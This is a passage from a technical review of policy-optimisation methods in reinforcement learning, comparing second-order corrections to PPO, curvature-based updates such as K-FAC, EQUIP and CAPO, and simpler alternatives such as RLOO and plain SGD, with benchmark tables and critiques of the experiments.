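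Including pairs raises the variance by half with the smaller deviations and triples it with the larger ones, which are at the edge of PPO's usual clipping range. Including every order restores the full product of ratios and all its noise. Tang and colleagues therefore let the second-order term be weighted by η, so an algorithm can apply only part of the correction.

### The 2020 experiments

Tang and colleagues first measured the error directly on ten small random problems with γ = 0.9. They estimated one policy's action values from another policy's data, stopping the series at order 0, 1 or 2. With exact rewards, the error fell sharply with each order. When they estimated the rewards from samples, the errors at orders 1 and 2 both rose. For similar policies, where the theory guarantees a benefit from higher orders, the two errors were nearly the same because sampling noise hid most of that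 benefit.

They then trained agents on 57 Atari games for 400 million frames, with three random seeds. Separate actor processes played the games and sent stretches of experience to a central learner. Running everything on one machine kept the actors' copies of the policy almost up to date. An objective with no correction for old data did worst, and the first-order objective with PPO's clipping did much better. The second-order objective did better still, in learning speed and final mean score.

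The first-order baseline took only one gradient step per batch, to keep up with the flow of data, whereas PPO normally takes several and gets much of its efficiency from doing so. The description also mentions clipping only for the first-order version, so the two versions may have differed in clipping as well as in the order of the objective.

A second experiment spread 512 actors over many machines and added artificial delays before the actors received the learner's latest policy. With small delays, first order and second order had about the same mean scores as V-trace, an established correction for old data. As the delays grew, all three got worse, but second order declined most slowly. The scores below are for four games.

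| Game | V-trace, no added delay | V-trace, severe delay | First order, no added delay | First order, severe delay | Second order, no added delay | Second order, severe delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 551 | 71 | 580 | 298 | 637 | 387 |
| Pong | 21 | −14 | 21 | 13 | 21 | 18.1 |
| Q*bert | 16,044 | 1,155 | 20,862 | 8,856 | 20,891 | 10,578 |
| Space Invaders | 13,503 | 1,029 | 13,544 | 2,955 | 13,171 | 4,399 |

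In the published scores for all 57 games, the second-order objective beat the first-order one on 33 games without added delay, lost on 18 and tied on six. With severe delays, it won on 48, lost on five and tied on four. Three seeds are too few to trust the result on any one game, but winning on 48 games is unlikely to be due to luck. The theory also predicts a larger advantage under delay, because a longer delay widens the gap between the policy that collected the data and the one being updated. However, severe delays also greatly reduced the second-order agent's performance, and fresher data would have helped it far more than the extra term did.

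The last experiment used R2D2, a distributed agent that learns action values from stored experience. The second-order version applies the first-order correction twice when it calculates the values to learn. After two billion frames, with only two seeds, its mean score was marginally higher than the first-order version's, and the median scores were very similar. The best weight on the extra correction was 0.2, chosen from five values including zero, and full weight did no better than zero. With two seeds, picking the best of five settings could by itself produce a marginal gain. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that corrections like theirs did not yet match a heavily biased method that makes no correction.

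### Reflective Policy Optimization

Gan and colleagues object to subtracting 1 from the probability ratio r in the second-order term. If the new policy is less likely than the old one to take some action, r − 1 is negative for that action. If a later action in the same trajectory has a negative advantage, multiplying the two gives a positive number, so the second-order term rewards making the bad later action more likely.

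The last row of the toy table is an example of this, and the objection is wrong there. The first-order term already penalises the later action in proportion to its advantage, −0.40. The second-order term reduces the penalty to −0.40 × 0.833 = −0.33 because the new policy will reach that state less often, but the sum of the two terms still discourages the bad action.

The objection is stronger in longer episodes. The combined weight on a later advantage is 1 plus the sum of all the earlier deviations. If 100 earlier ratios are all 0.98, the weight is 1 − 2 = −1, and the objective then rewards bad actions and penalises good ones. The correct weight is the product of the ratios, about 0.13, which can never be negative. Stopping the series after the pairwise terms can therefore reverse the sign of an update once enough small changes have built up.

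The reflective policy optimisation (RPO) algorithm drops the 1. It adds a term, r × r′ × A(s′,a′), to PPO's clipped objective for each pair of consecutive actions, and clips the two ratios separately. If the later action was good, this term raises the probability of both actions.

However, RPO does not approximate the return more accurately. In the toy problem, its unclipped extra term is 0.2(θ−0.4) − 2(θ−0.4)². The quadratic part is right, but the linear part repeats the second decision's share of the policy gradient, which L already includes. With the extra term at full weight, the total peaks at θ = 0.55 instead of 0.5. The improvement bound that Gan and colleagues prove for RPO has the same weakness. Part of its penalty is proportional to the policy change, not to its square, so the bound can't guarantee that small steps help.

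RPO did well in their tests anyway. These are average returns over ten seeds on five of the six simulated robotics tasks.

| Task | PPO | TayPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,408 | −137 | 3,495 |
| Walker2d | 3,643 | 5.7 | 4,025 |
| Swimmer | 134 | −22 | 157 |
| Reacher | −5.2 | −66.5 | −4.9 |
| Humanoid | 5,608 | 3,717 | 5,793 |

Gan and colleagues blame TayPO's collapse on the 1 in r − 1. A simpler explanation is that TayPO has no clipping. They list 320 gradient steps per batch for RPO. If TayPO took as many, it was making many updates per batch without clipping, like the unclipped surrogate in the original PPO experiments, which also failed badly on HalfCheetah. TayPO learned something useful only on Humanoid, for which they used a learning rate 30 times smaller. This is consistent with TayPO's steps being too large on the other tasks, though only a test of TayPO with clipping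 could settle the question.

RPO beat PPO on 41 of 54 Atari games, lost on 12 and tied on one, using three seeds. Gan and colleagues report an average improvement of at least 70%, but more than half of that comes from two games, Asteroids and Venture. Extending the products to three and four ratios raised the HalfCheetah score further, to 4,239 and 4,381, but added more settings to tune. These results are decent evidence that linking neighbouring decisions can help, but they provide little evidence about whether the series itself is useful, because RPO doesn't follow it.

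### A case where pairs matter

A first-order objective does not capture the benefit of two changes that are useful only together. Liu and Xiong study this problem in systems where one model, the orchestrator, chooses which of several language-model workers to call next and what each may read. An episode has at most five decisions, so the objective's series expansion is short and its noise is manageable.

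In one small test problem, every possible change had a first-order score of exactly zero, but the second-order score revealed an available gain of 0.148. The algorithm also checks each proposed update on fresh trajectories and adopts it only if a statistical lower bound on the improvement is positive.

They then trained orchestrators on modified versions of five standard benchmarks, and repeated the training without the second-order term. Removing the term lowered accuracy by 17.3 percentage points on MBPP and 7.2 on HumanEval, which both test programming. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points or less on two other benchmarks and did not fall on MATH. On the programming tasks, the useful pair of steps was writing a program and then testing and repairing it. The repair step is useless without a program to repair, and the orchestrator trained without the second-order term never proposed that step.

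These effects are large, but most versions were trained only twice. The setting also suits the second-order term unusually well. The orchestrator began by choosing at random and had only one round of training, in which the algorithm could jump to a policy far from the starting one. PPO would make many smaller updates and collect new data after each, so once the orchestrator wrote programs more often, the advantage of repairing them could rise in the next round. Liu and Xiong's comparison doesn't show whether repeated first-order updates would have found the same pairs.

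### Why PPO has kept the first-order objective

The second-order correction takes little computation, since it needs only a running total, but it is small when the policy has barely moved and noisy when it has moved a long way. At the old policy every ratio is 1, so both factors in each pair are zero and the second-order term has no gradient. In ordinary PPO it therefore can't affect the first step of a round, and clipping restrains the later steps where it might matter. In the next round, PPO estimates new advantages from new data, which corrects much of the error without any extra term.

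Siboni (2026) tested this trade-off in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* with a correction that includes every order. It multiplies each PPO ratio by the product of the earlier ratios raised to a power α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives PPO, and α = 1 gives the full correction.

On a small sequence problem, Siboni could calculate the true gradient for two policies that were far apart and compare the estimates with it. A cosine of 1 means an estimate points in the same direction as the true gradient.

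| Correction | Mean squared error of the estimated gain | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 0.296 | 0.20 |
| α = 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.53 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.81 |
| Full (α = 1) | 2.90 | – |

PPO's surrogate pointed in a poor direction, and a partial correction improved the direction and reduced the error. The full correction was unbiased but had about ten times PPO's error. In a further test on a language model with half a billion parameters, the partial correction with α = 0.1 raised the average return early in training by 6.7 percentage points over PPO and beat PPO on all 16 paired seeds. The full correction raised it by 0.1 points.

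Siboni designed that task so that the right final choice depended on an early one. On realistic scheduling problems with published settings, the policy changed so little between batches that there was almost nothing to correct, and the corrected version won only four of 60 paired comparisons. Larger policy changes didn't reliably help either, because clipping often already limited the error.

Researchers who train language models have handled the trade-off between bias and noise differently. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the product of all ratios up to each token, which makes the gradient estimate unbiased but noisy. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) avoids this noise by keeping the single-token ratio, and bounds the remaining error.

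Siboni did find a use for the correction early in training, when each new batch takes substantial resources to collect. Making 30 passes over each batch during this period with the correction on produced faster learning than PPO on difficult tasks, and faster than the same 30 passes without it. Keeping the correction on for the whole run made the results worse. Where PPO's performance held up, it eventually reached the same level, so the benefit was needing less data, but this required several times as many gradient steps per batch.

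## The case for using curvature in the update

The second-order term in the previous section changes the objective. Other researchers keep the objective and change how the algorithm computes a step from it. A first-order optimiser uses only the gradient, which gives the direction in which the return rises fastest but not how far the rise continues. The optimiser therefore has to take small steps, and each new policy needs new data. Curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, could show where a longer step is safe.

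### The Fisher matrix and the Hessian

"Curvature" can mean the Fisher matrix or the Hessian of the return, and only the Hessian depends on the rewards. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* tracks both, because an update that barely changes the return can still change the policy a lot, and therefore the data for the next round.

Newton's method uses the Hessian, H, to approximate the return with a quadratic that has the same value, slope and curvature at the current parameters. It then moves to the point where that quadratic is flat. For a gradient g, the step is −H⁻¹g. In the toy problem at θ = 0.4, the gradient is 0.4 and the Hessian is −4, so the step is +0.1. Because the return in this problem is quadratic, the step lands exactly on the best policy, θ = 0.5, which TRPO overshot.

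But a point where the gradient is zero can also be a minimum. If the agent is rewarded when its two decisions match, the gradient at θ = 0.4 is −0.4 and the Hessian is +4. Newton's step is again +0.1, but it now leads to the worst policy, θ = 0.5. The natural gradient points in the right direction in both versions, because the Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues and so can't turn an uphill step into a downhill one.

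### What the Hessian contains

Manivannan and Venkataraman (2026), in *Second-Order Actor-Critic Methods for Discounted MDPs via Policy Hessian Decomposition*, split the Hessian of the return into parts, following earlier work that includes a 2016 paper by Furmston, Lever and Barber:

H = H₁ + H₂ + H₁₂ + H₁₂ᵀ

H₁ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s)ᵀ

H₂ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) ∇²log π(a|s)

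H₁₂ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) ∇Q(s,a)ᵀ

H₁ is a Fisher matrix with each action weighted by its value, and H₂ comes from the curvature of the log-probabilities. Adding them gives something simpler. For any action, π times (∇log π ∇log πᵀ + ∇²log π) equals ∇²π, so

H₁ + H₂ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇²π(a|s) Q(s,a).

As with the policy gradient, replacing Q with the advantage does not change the result, which is the second derivative of the surrogate L at the old policy. L therefore already contains these two parts of the Hessian.

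L omits the cross terms, H₁₂ and its transpose. The gradient ∇Q(s,a) measures how the value of an action changes when the policy's later decisions change, and H₁₂ combines this with the change in the action's own probability. The cross terms are the interactions between decisions that the second-order term of the series expansion estimates.

In the toy problem at θ = 0.4, H₁ is +4.33 and H₂ is −4.33, so they cancel, as they must when L is a straight line. The cross terms come from the first decision. Raising θ makes a 1 more likely there but lowers its value at a rate of 1, because the second decision is then less likely to be a 0. It also makes a first decision of 0 less likely and raises its value at the same rate. H₁₂ is therefore 1 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −2. The second decision adds nothing because no decisions follow it. The two cross terms sum to −4, which is the whole Hessian.

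An optimiser that used only H₁ + H₂ would have no information here about where the return stops rising.

### Why few algorithms use the full Hessian

Manivannan and Venkataraman's main concern is noise. An action's value depends on the rest of the trajectory, so estimates of its gradient vary widely from sample to sample. An implementation can also easily get the curvature wrong, because differentiating the sampled surrogate twice treats the sampled states and advantages as constants and so gives only H₁ + H₂.

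The Hessian is also usually indefinite, so the return curves upward in some directions and downward in others. Newton's step can then move toward a saddle point or a minimum, and where the curvature is close to zero, dividing by it produces a very large step.

The last problem is the memory and computation the Hessian requires. With n parameters, it has n² entries, and inverting it takes computation proportional to n³. Hessian-vector products avoid building the matrix, as Fisher-vector products do in TRPO, because differentiating gᵀΔ gives HΔ directly. They solve this problem fairly well but not the other two, so most of the methods below either go back to the Fisher matrix or drop the cross terms.

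### Cheaper versions of the Fisher matrix

For a single sample, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and an error signal at its outputs. The sample's contribution to the Fisher matrix therefore factors into one small matrix for the inputs and one for the outputs. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) averages these two matrices separately across samples and ignores interactions between layers. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, the full block of the Fisher matrix has 4.3 billion entries, while the two factors together have 131,072. Inverting the factors is enough to invert the approximate block.

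Yuhuai Wu and colleagues brought K-FAC to actor-critic learning in 2017 with ACKTR, which combined it with a trust region. In 2025, Creus Castanyer and colleagues used this kind of structured preconditioning, along with skip connections, to counter gradient degradation in large networks. This goal differs from correcting the error in L, because a large network can need better-scaled gradients even when the surrogate is perfectly accurate.

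Huo, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, go further and replace the Fisher matrix with λI + ℓℓᵀ, where ℓ is ∇log π(a|s) for one sample and λ is a damping constant. The inverse has a closed form,

(1/λ) (I − ℓℓᵀ/(λ + ℓᵀℓ)),

so multiplying it by the gradient takes only a few vector operations. Their algorithm, SMAC, shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along ℓ and multiplies everything else by 1/λ.

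It is doubtful that the formula uses much curvature. With one sample, the gradient is ℓ times the advantage, so it is parallel to ℓ and the formula changes only the step's length. The main experiments use the average of ℓ over a batch of 1,000 steps, which cut optimisation time by about 80%. But ∇log π averages to zero over a policy's own actions, so this batch average is sampling noise. Removing it could still help, because a constant error in the advantages adds a multiple of the average to the gradient, and the formula removes part of it. That benefit would come from reducing noise rather than from using curvature.

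Huo and colleagues compared SMAC with four versions of the same actor-critic algorithm, each with a different optimiser. Conjugate gradient and K-FAC both approximate the natural gradient. The table gives final average returns on six simulated robots.

| Task | SGD | Adam | Conjugate gradient | K-FAC | SMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −1,672 | −646 | 1,766 | 513 | 2,936 |
| Hopper | 181 | 304 | 173 | 305 | 331 |
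| Swimmer | 12.4 | 17.3 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 28.5 |
| Walker | 213 | 79 | 230 | 84 | 204 |
| Humanoid | 4,539 | 3,105 | 3,175 | 261 | 4,625 |
| Pusher | −434 | −568 | −441 | −1,086 | −408 |

SMAC had the best average on five of the six tasks. But on Humanoid and Pusher, the gap between SMAC and plain SGD was within the variation between seeds, which is consistent with the suspicion that SMAC's update is close to a rescaled gradient. K-FAC did badly on several tasks, but the version tested had no trust region, so this is not a fair test of ACKTR.

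Some of these scores are also very low. For comparison, PPO reached 3,643 on Walker2d and 134 on Swimmer in Gan and colleagues' tests of reflective policy optimisation. SMAC's HalfCheetah score is higher than the 2,408 PPO reached in those tests, and the training budgets and task versions may differ. Still, leading this table doesn't show that a method can compete with PPO.

### Newton-type methods

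Cubic regularisation makes Newton's method safe on an indefinite Hessian. If M limits how fast the Hessian changes, the return after a step Δ is at least

J + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ − (M/6)‖Δ‖³.

A cubic-regularised method maximises this lower bound. The logic is the same as in TRPO's theorem, but the bound includes the curvature of the return. The cubic penalty keeps the step finite even where the return curves upward. The method can also leave a point where the gradient is zero but the policy is bad, such as θ = 0.5 in the reversed toy problem.

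Maniyar and colleagues applied this idea to policy search in 2024, estimating both the gradient and the Hessian from sampled trajectories. This estimate of the return's Hessian includes the cross terms and their noise. VR-SCP, a 2025 method from Khorasani and colleagues, adds a technique for reducing that noise.

Chen (2026), in *Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested VR-SCP against soft actor-critic (SAC) on six simulated robots. After 300,000 steps, VR-SCP had learned almost nothing, scoring −576 on HalfCheetah to SAC's 8,875 and 206 on Walker2d to SAC's 2,220. The comparison is harsh on VR-SCP, as Chen partly acknowledges. VR-SCP ran with settings meant for older versions of the tasks, and SAC reuses each stored step for many updates. The 300,000 steps are also less than a third of what TRPO used for a single update of the hopper in 2015. VR-SCP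 is clearly a poor choice when data are this scarce, but the test shows little about how it would do with more.

#### A second-order actor-critic

Manivannan and Venkataraman drop the cross terms. They argue that if the critic has its own parameters and learns faster than the policy, the algorithm can treat the critic as fixed while it updates the policy. The critic's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is then about zero, so H₁₂ disappears.

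This removes the cross terms from the calculation, but the return still has them. A fast critic keeps up with the policy, so its values change as the policy changes. Manivannan and Venkataraman acknowledge that the true action values still depend on the policy. Their first method, ACGN1, uses the remaining terms, H₁ + H₂, whose sum is the surrogate's own curvature and is zero in the toy problem.

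The second method, ACGN2, keeps only H₂. For common simple policies, H₂ never curves upward as long as the action values aren't negative, so it gives a safe direction. In the toy problem, H₂ is −4.33 and the step is 0.092, close to Newton's 0.1. This is partly luck, because adding 1 to the final reward whatever the agent does leaves the best policy unchanged but changes H₂ to −12.67 and shrinks the step to 0.032. Most of H₂ is a Fisher matrix scaled by the size of the values, which accounts for −4.0 of the original −4.33.

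They compared both methods with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, and with the natural gradient. ACGN2 learned fastest at balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, where the policies had only 8 and 32 parameters. With neural networks, the advantage was smaller. On a robot arm, ACGN2 learned faster but more erratically, and ACGN1 did about as well as the natural gradient. On Humanoid, ACGN1 and the natural gradient learned faster and more steadily than ACGN2, though ACGN2 ended slightly higher.

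#### EQUIP

Chen's own method, EQUIP, adjusts the gradient that SAC passes to Adam. SAC trains its policy to choose actions with high critic values while staying fairly random. The critic and the stored states stay fixed during each policy update, so the curvature of the policy loss also leaves out the cross terms.

At regular intervals, EQUIP measures the curvature only in the directions spanned by the current gradient and up to 31 recent ones, which takes at most 32 Hessian-vector products. It then multiplies the gradient's component in each direction by a weight of 1 − κμ, where μ is the curvature in that direction and κ is the sum of the curvatures divided by the sum of their squares. EQUIP keeps each weight between 1/3 and 3. With curvatures of +3 and −1, κ is 0.2 and the weights are 0.4 and 1.2, so the weighted curvatures are +1.2 and −1.2, which sum to zero.

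Chen wants upward and downward curvature to cancel because of how they affect gradient descent. Nearby parameter settings draw together where the loss curves upward and spread apart where it curves downward, and Chen argues that too much of either can hurt. Cancelling them doesn't obviously produce a better step, so EQUIP adds safeguards. It rescales the adjusted gradient so that its predicted first-order improvement matches the original's, then mixes 30% of it with 70% of the original. It uses the mixture only if a quadratic model predicts a lower loss. The final gradient can differ from the original by at most about 22 degrees in direction and 8% in length.

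The table gives average returns over all of training. The Newton variant uses the same procedure as EQUIP but shrinks the update along directions with large positive or negative curvature. The last column shows EQUIP with the curvature averaged over four batches of data instead of taken from one.

| Task | SAC | Newton variant | EQUIP | EQUIP, four batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6,434 | 6,486 | 6,767 | 6,182 |
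| Walker2d | 1,152 | 1,289 | 1,538 | 1,564 |
| Ant | 950 | 949 | 1,003 | 929 |
| Humanoid | 641 | 639 | 693 | 599 |
| Swimmer | 38.5 | 38.3 | 39.1 | 38.7 |
| Pusher | −30.7 | −31.5 | −30.1 | −31.8 |

EQUIP beat SAC by 33% on Walker2d, which is too large a gain to attribute to luck with ten seeds, and by 1% to 8% on the other tasks. But the results in the last column are hard to reconcile with the theory that the gain came from knowing the curvature. Averaging over more data should make the curvature estimate more accurate and so improve the score, yet it lowered the score on five tasks and, on four of them, took it below that of plain SAC.

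The results also depend heavily on how often EQUIP remeasures the curvature. On Ant, its final return was 2,233 when it remeasured every 50 updates and 1,392 when it remeasured every 64, compared with 1,858 for SAC. The main results use the better of the two intervals for each task, 50 for Ant and 64 for Swimmer, while SAC ran with its default settings. Some of the smaller gains could easily come from this tuning.

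### Choosing tokens by curvature

For a language model with billions of parameters, even K-FAC takes too much memory. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients* introduced curvature-aware policy optimisation (CAPO) in October 2025, which uses curvature to choose the training data rather than to reshape the gradient.

CAPO models only the network's last layer, which converts internal features into a score for each possible token. For each token in the batch, it computes the step Δ that Adam would take in that layer because of that token. It then estimates the resulting change in the objective, gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ, and in the policy, ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix. If either estimate is outside a preset limit, CAPO leaves the token out of the real update. Only a few dozen tokens have a realistic chance of being sampled at each position, so the vectors are mostly zeros, and the calculation takes less than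 3% of training time. The derivation of H keeps the state visits and advantages fixed, so H is again the surrogate's curvature.

The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The cautious setting used 1,152 responses per update, while the aggressive one used 96 and a learning rate five times higher. With the aggressive setting, GRPO, its variant Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE all learned quickly and then collapsed to below the accuracy of the untrained model. CAPO, which rejected at most about 8% of tokens, stayed stable. Compared with cautious GRPO, it needed 30 times fewer responses on the training benchmark and 9 times fewer on a set of eight test benchmarks.

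The factor of 30 reflects both the aggressive setting, which made every method learn faster at first, and CAPO's own contribution, which was to prevent the collapse. The experiments didn't include settings between the two extremes, where GRPO might have been both stable and reasonably fast, or a simpler rule, such as dropping the tokens with the largest gradients.

PPO's clipping couldn't have prevented the collapse in these runs, because the algorithm made only one update per batch, and clipping has no effect on the first update. In separate runs with two or five updates per batch, GRPO with the usual ε of 0.2 still collapsed. Tighter clipping made training more stable but lowered accuracy. This is decent evidence that clipping alone is not enough when the learning rate is high.

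CAPO also has a theorem guaranteeing improvement, but it doesn't apply to the experiments. For responses of up to 1,024 tokens, advantages of up to 1 and the experiments' limit on policy change, the theorem requires a predicted improvement of more than 8,500, whereas a correct answer earns about 1. The practical version also accepts tokens whose predicted effect is slightly negative.

### What curvature adds to Adam

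None of these tests includes PPO with tuned settings. The closest is CAPO's comparison with GRPO, which shares PPO's clipped objective.

| Method | Curvature | Main comparison | Seeds | Progress counted in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACGN1 and ACGN2 | Surrogate's Hessian, or part of it | REINFORCE, natural gradient | 5 | Episodes |
| K-FAC and SMAC | Approximate Fisher matrix | Actor-critic with SGD, Adam or conjugate gradient | 5 | Simulator steps |
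| VR-SCP | Hessian of the return | SAC | 10 | Simulator steps |
| EQUIP | Hessian of SAC's policy loss | SAC | 10 | Simulator steps |
| CAPO | Last-layer Hessian and Fisher matrix | GRPO, Dr. GRPO, REINFORCE | 5 | Responses |

All of these results measure progress against the amount of data used, which favours methods that do more computation on each sample. Manivannan and Venkataraman also measured running time, and both of their methods took longer than the natural gradient, which took longer than REINFORCE. They argue that faster learning makes up for the extra time, but they report the time for a whole run rather than the time to reach a given return. The overhead hardly matters for CAPO, because generating responses takes far longer than choosing among tokens.

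An objection to using curvature is that Adam already provides a crude version of it. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, which evens out differences in scale. Suppose we measure one parameter in units ten times smaller, so its value is ten times larger. In the original units, the plain gradient step then shrinks by a factor of 100, Adam's shrinks by a factor of 10, and the natural gradient's stays the same. Adam therefore removes one of the two factors of 10 with little extra computation, but it can't correct for interactions between parameters.

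The evidence suggests that using curvature can improve on Adam, though usually not by much. In Huo and colleagues' tests, the natural gradient, computed by conjugate gradient, beat Adam on five of the six robots, but that algorithm took only one step per batch, which is when the quality of the step matters most. Every version of SAC in Chen's experiments used Adam, so EQUIP's typical gain of a few per cent is a direct estimate of what its curvature adjustment adds.

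Small steps also make curvature less important. In the toy problem, curvature removes half of the gain that the slope predicts for a step of 0.1, but only 5% for a step of 0.01.

PPO also recalculates the gradient at every step. After a small step Δ, the gradient of the unclipped surrogate is roughly g + (H₁ + H₂)Δ, so PPO's later steps account for the surrogate's curvature without calculating it. ACGN1 and CAPO use extra computation on the same two terms. PPO's repeated gradients miss only the cross terms, whose effect enters with the next batch of data. Many small steps still make slow progress when the surrogate curves far more sharply in some directions than in others, so better scaling could reduce the computation PPO needs. It would help an algorithm like TRPO more, because TRPO takes one large step per batch.

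## The case that even simpler updates are enough

Some researchers have added higher-order terms or curvature to PPO. Others have removed the clip, the probability ratio, the critic and even Adam from it. For language models, which start from a good pretrained policy, these removals often reduce performance only slightly.

### One gradient step per batch

The first step of a PPO round ignores the clip, so with only one step per batch, clipping never acts. For a single sample inside the clipping range, the gradient of the PPO objective is

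∇(rA) = r A ∇log π(a|s),

and at r = 1 this is A ∇log π(a|s), the plain policy gradient. *A2C is a special case of PPO* (2022) concludes from this derivation that A2C is PPO with one pass over each batch. (The pass has to be a single step. If the algorithm splits the batch into minibatches, the ratios have already moved by the second one.)

The data must also come from the current policy. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) runs GRPO and PPO with one step per batch, but its system generates responses asynchronously, so parts of a response can come from an older policy.

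The gradient estimate is unbiased when the policy takes one step on fresh data, but *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) points out that this uses data inefficiently because each response contributes to only one step.

### REINFORCE with a simple baseline

REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the reward of the whole trajectory, minus a baseline. As Shen and colleagues point out, this credits an action with rewards that came before it, which adds noise. This hardly matters for language models, which usually get a reward only at the end of a response.

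Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that RLHF needs little more than this. Their best method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples k responses to each prompt and sets

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (mean reward of the other k − 1 responses).

If one response in four earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is +1 and each of the others has an advantage of −1/3. These are GRPO's advantages without the division by the standard deviation, multiplied by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of responses. Leaving each response's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient unbiased.

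They trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia to summarise posts, and trained both Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Llama to hold helpful and harmless conversations. GPT-4 then compared the models' responses with reference responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Conversation, Pythia | Conversation, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
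| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, average past reward as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Plain policy gradient with a critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

Every simpler method beat PPO on every task, and the critic is a likelier reason than clipping. Relying more on the critic's estimates steadily lowered the reward. Clipping probably wasn't the main reason, because it affected less than 5% of the loss on average and removing it raised the reward only slightly, if at all.

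The PPO runs also look weak. On the conversation task, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and 61 for RLOO with k = 4. A judge is unlikely to prefer such short answers, and better tuning might have closed some of the gap.

Others have since built on the approach. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) groups REINFORCE with ReMax and REINFORCE++, a 2025 variant, as pure policy-gradient methods. But results on problems with checkable answers give less support for removing clipping without replacing it.

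*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* distinguishes two uses of the ratio: weighting each sample and deciding when to clip it. The main test used a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, with two updates per batch. Training with GRPO hardly changed when it kept the clip but gave every unclipped sample a weight of 1, but became unstable when it kept the weights and dropped the clip. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, stayed stable without clipping for 300 training steps. A method with neither ratio nor clip collapsed unless it had a strong KL penalty.

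With one update per batch, GRPO improved for a while and then collapsed within 800 steps. Stale data can't explain the collapse, because every update used fresh data. A weak KL penalty towards the initial model didn't prevent it.

The proposed remedy is to skip any response whose tokens had an average log-probability above −0.15, or a typical token probability of about 0.86. Changing an outcome's probability p by a small amount δ moves the policy by a KL divergence of at least approximately δ²/(2p(1−p)). This minimum is about 25 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. Skipping the high-probability responses kept training stable with one update per batch, whereas skipping the same share at random led to collapse within 100 steps. With several updates per batch, the method roughly matched GRPO on mathematics, averaging 26.0 against 25.5 with the 3-billion-parameter model and 34.0 against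 33.0 with a smaller one. It also shortened an epoch from 3.37 hours to 2.85 because it does not use the old policy's probabilities.

So the ratio seems unnecessary when there are few updates per batch, but some restraint on the policy is often still needed. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ahmadian and colleagues, whose reward already included a KL penalty. The Countdown runs had a weak penalty or none. They also used small models, so a larger model might behave differently.

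### SGD in place of AdamW

Adam gives each parameter its own learning rate and follows a running average of recent gradients (momentum) instead of the latest one. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers carried AdamW over from earlier stages of language-model training essentially unchanged.

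In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replaced Adam with plain SGD, which has no momentum or individual learning rates for each parameter, so it stores no running averages. They trained three models with GRPO on 35,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks, five in mathematics and one in science. They also tried SGD with momentum, and RMSProp, which has Adam's individual learning rates but no momentum. The table gives average scores with responses limited to roughly 3,000 and 8,000 tokens at test time.

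| Model | Response limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3K | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8K | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3K | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8K | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3K | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8K | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

SGD beat AdamW in five of the six rows, usually by a small margin. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and one more correct answer on either raises the average by more than half a point, so we can safely conclude only that SGD is about as good as AdamW. Even that is surprising, because SGD usually does badly at training large language models.

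SGD's clearest advantage was in programming, where it raised the share of problems Qwen3-1.7B solved on the first attempt by 8.7 percentage points. In a longer run of 500 steps on synthetic puzzles, AdamW finished 0.6 to 1.5 points ahead. With PPO instead of GRPO, the two optimizers performed similarly on the larger Qwen model, but on one mathematics benchmark the smaller model scored 37.4 with SGD and 43.4 with AdamW.

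SGD needs a much higher learning rate than AdamW, 0.1 instead of 0.000001. On Qwen3-8B, rates of 0.1 and 1 worked, 0.01 was too slow, and training crashed at 10. SGD also saved 15.7 GB of memory on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

SGD also left almost all of the weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues highlight that it changed fewer than 0.02% of the parameters. That fits Qwen3-8B, where SGD changed about 0.01% and AdamW about 9%, but SGD's share varied between runs and reached 0.46%.

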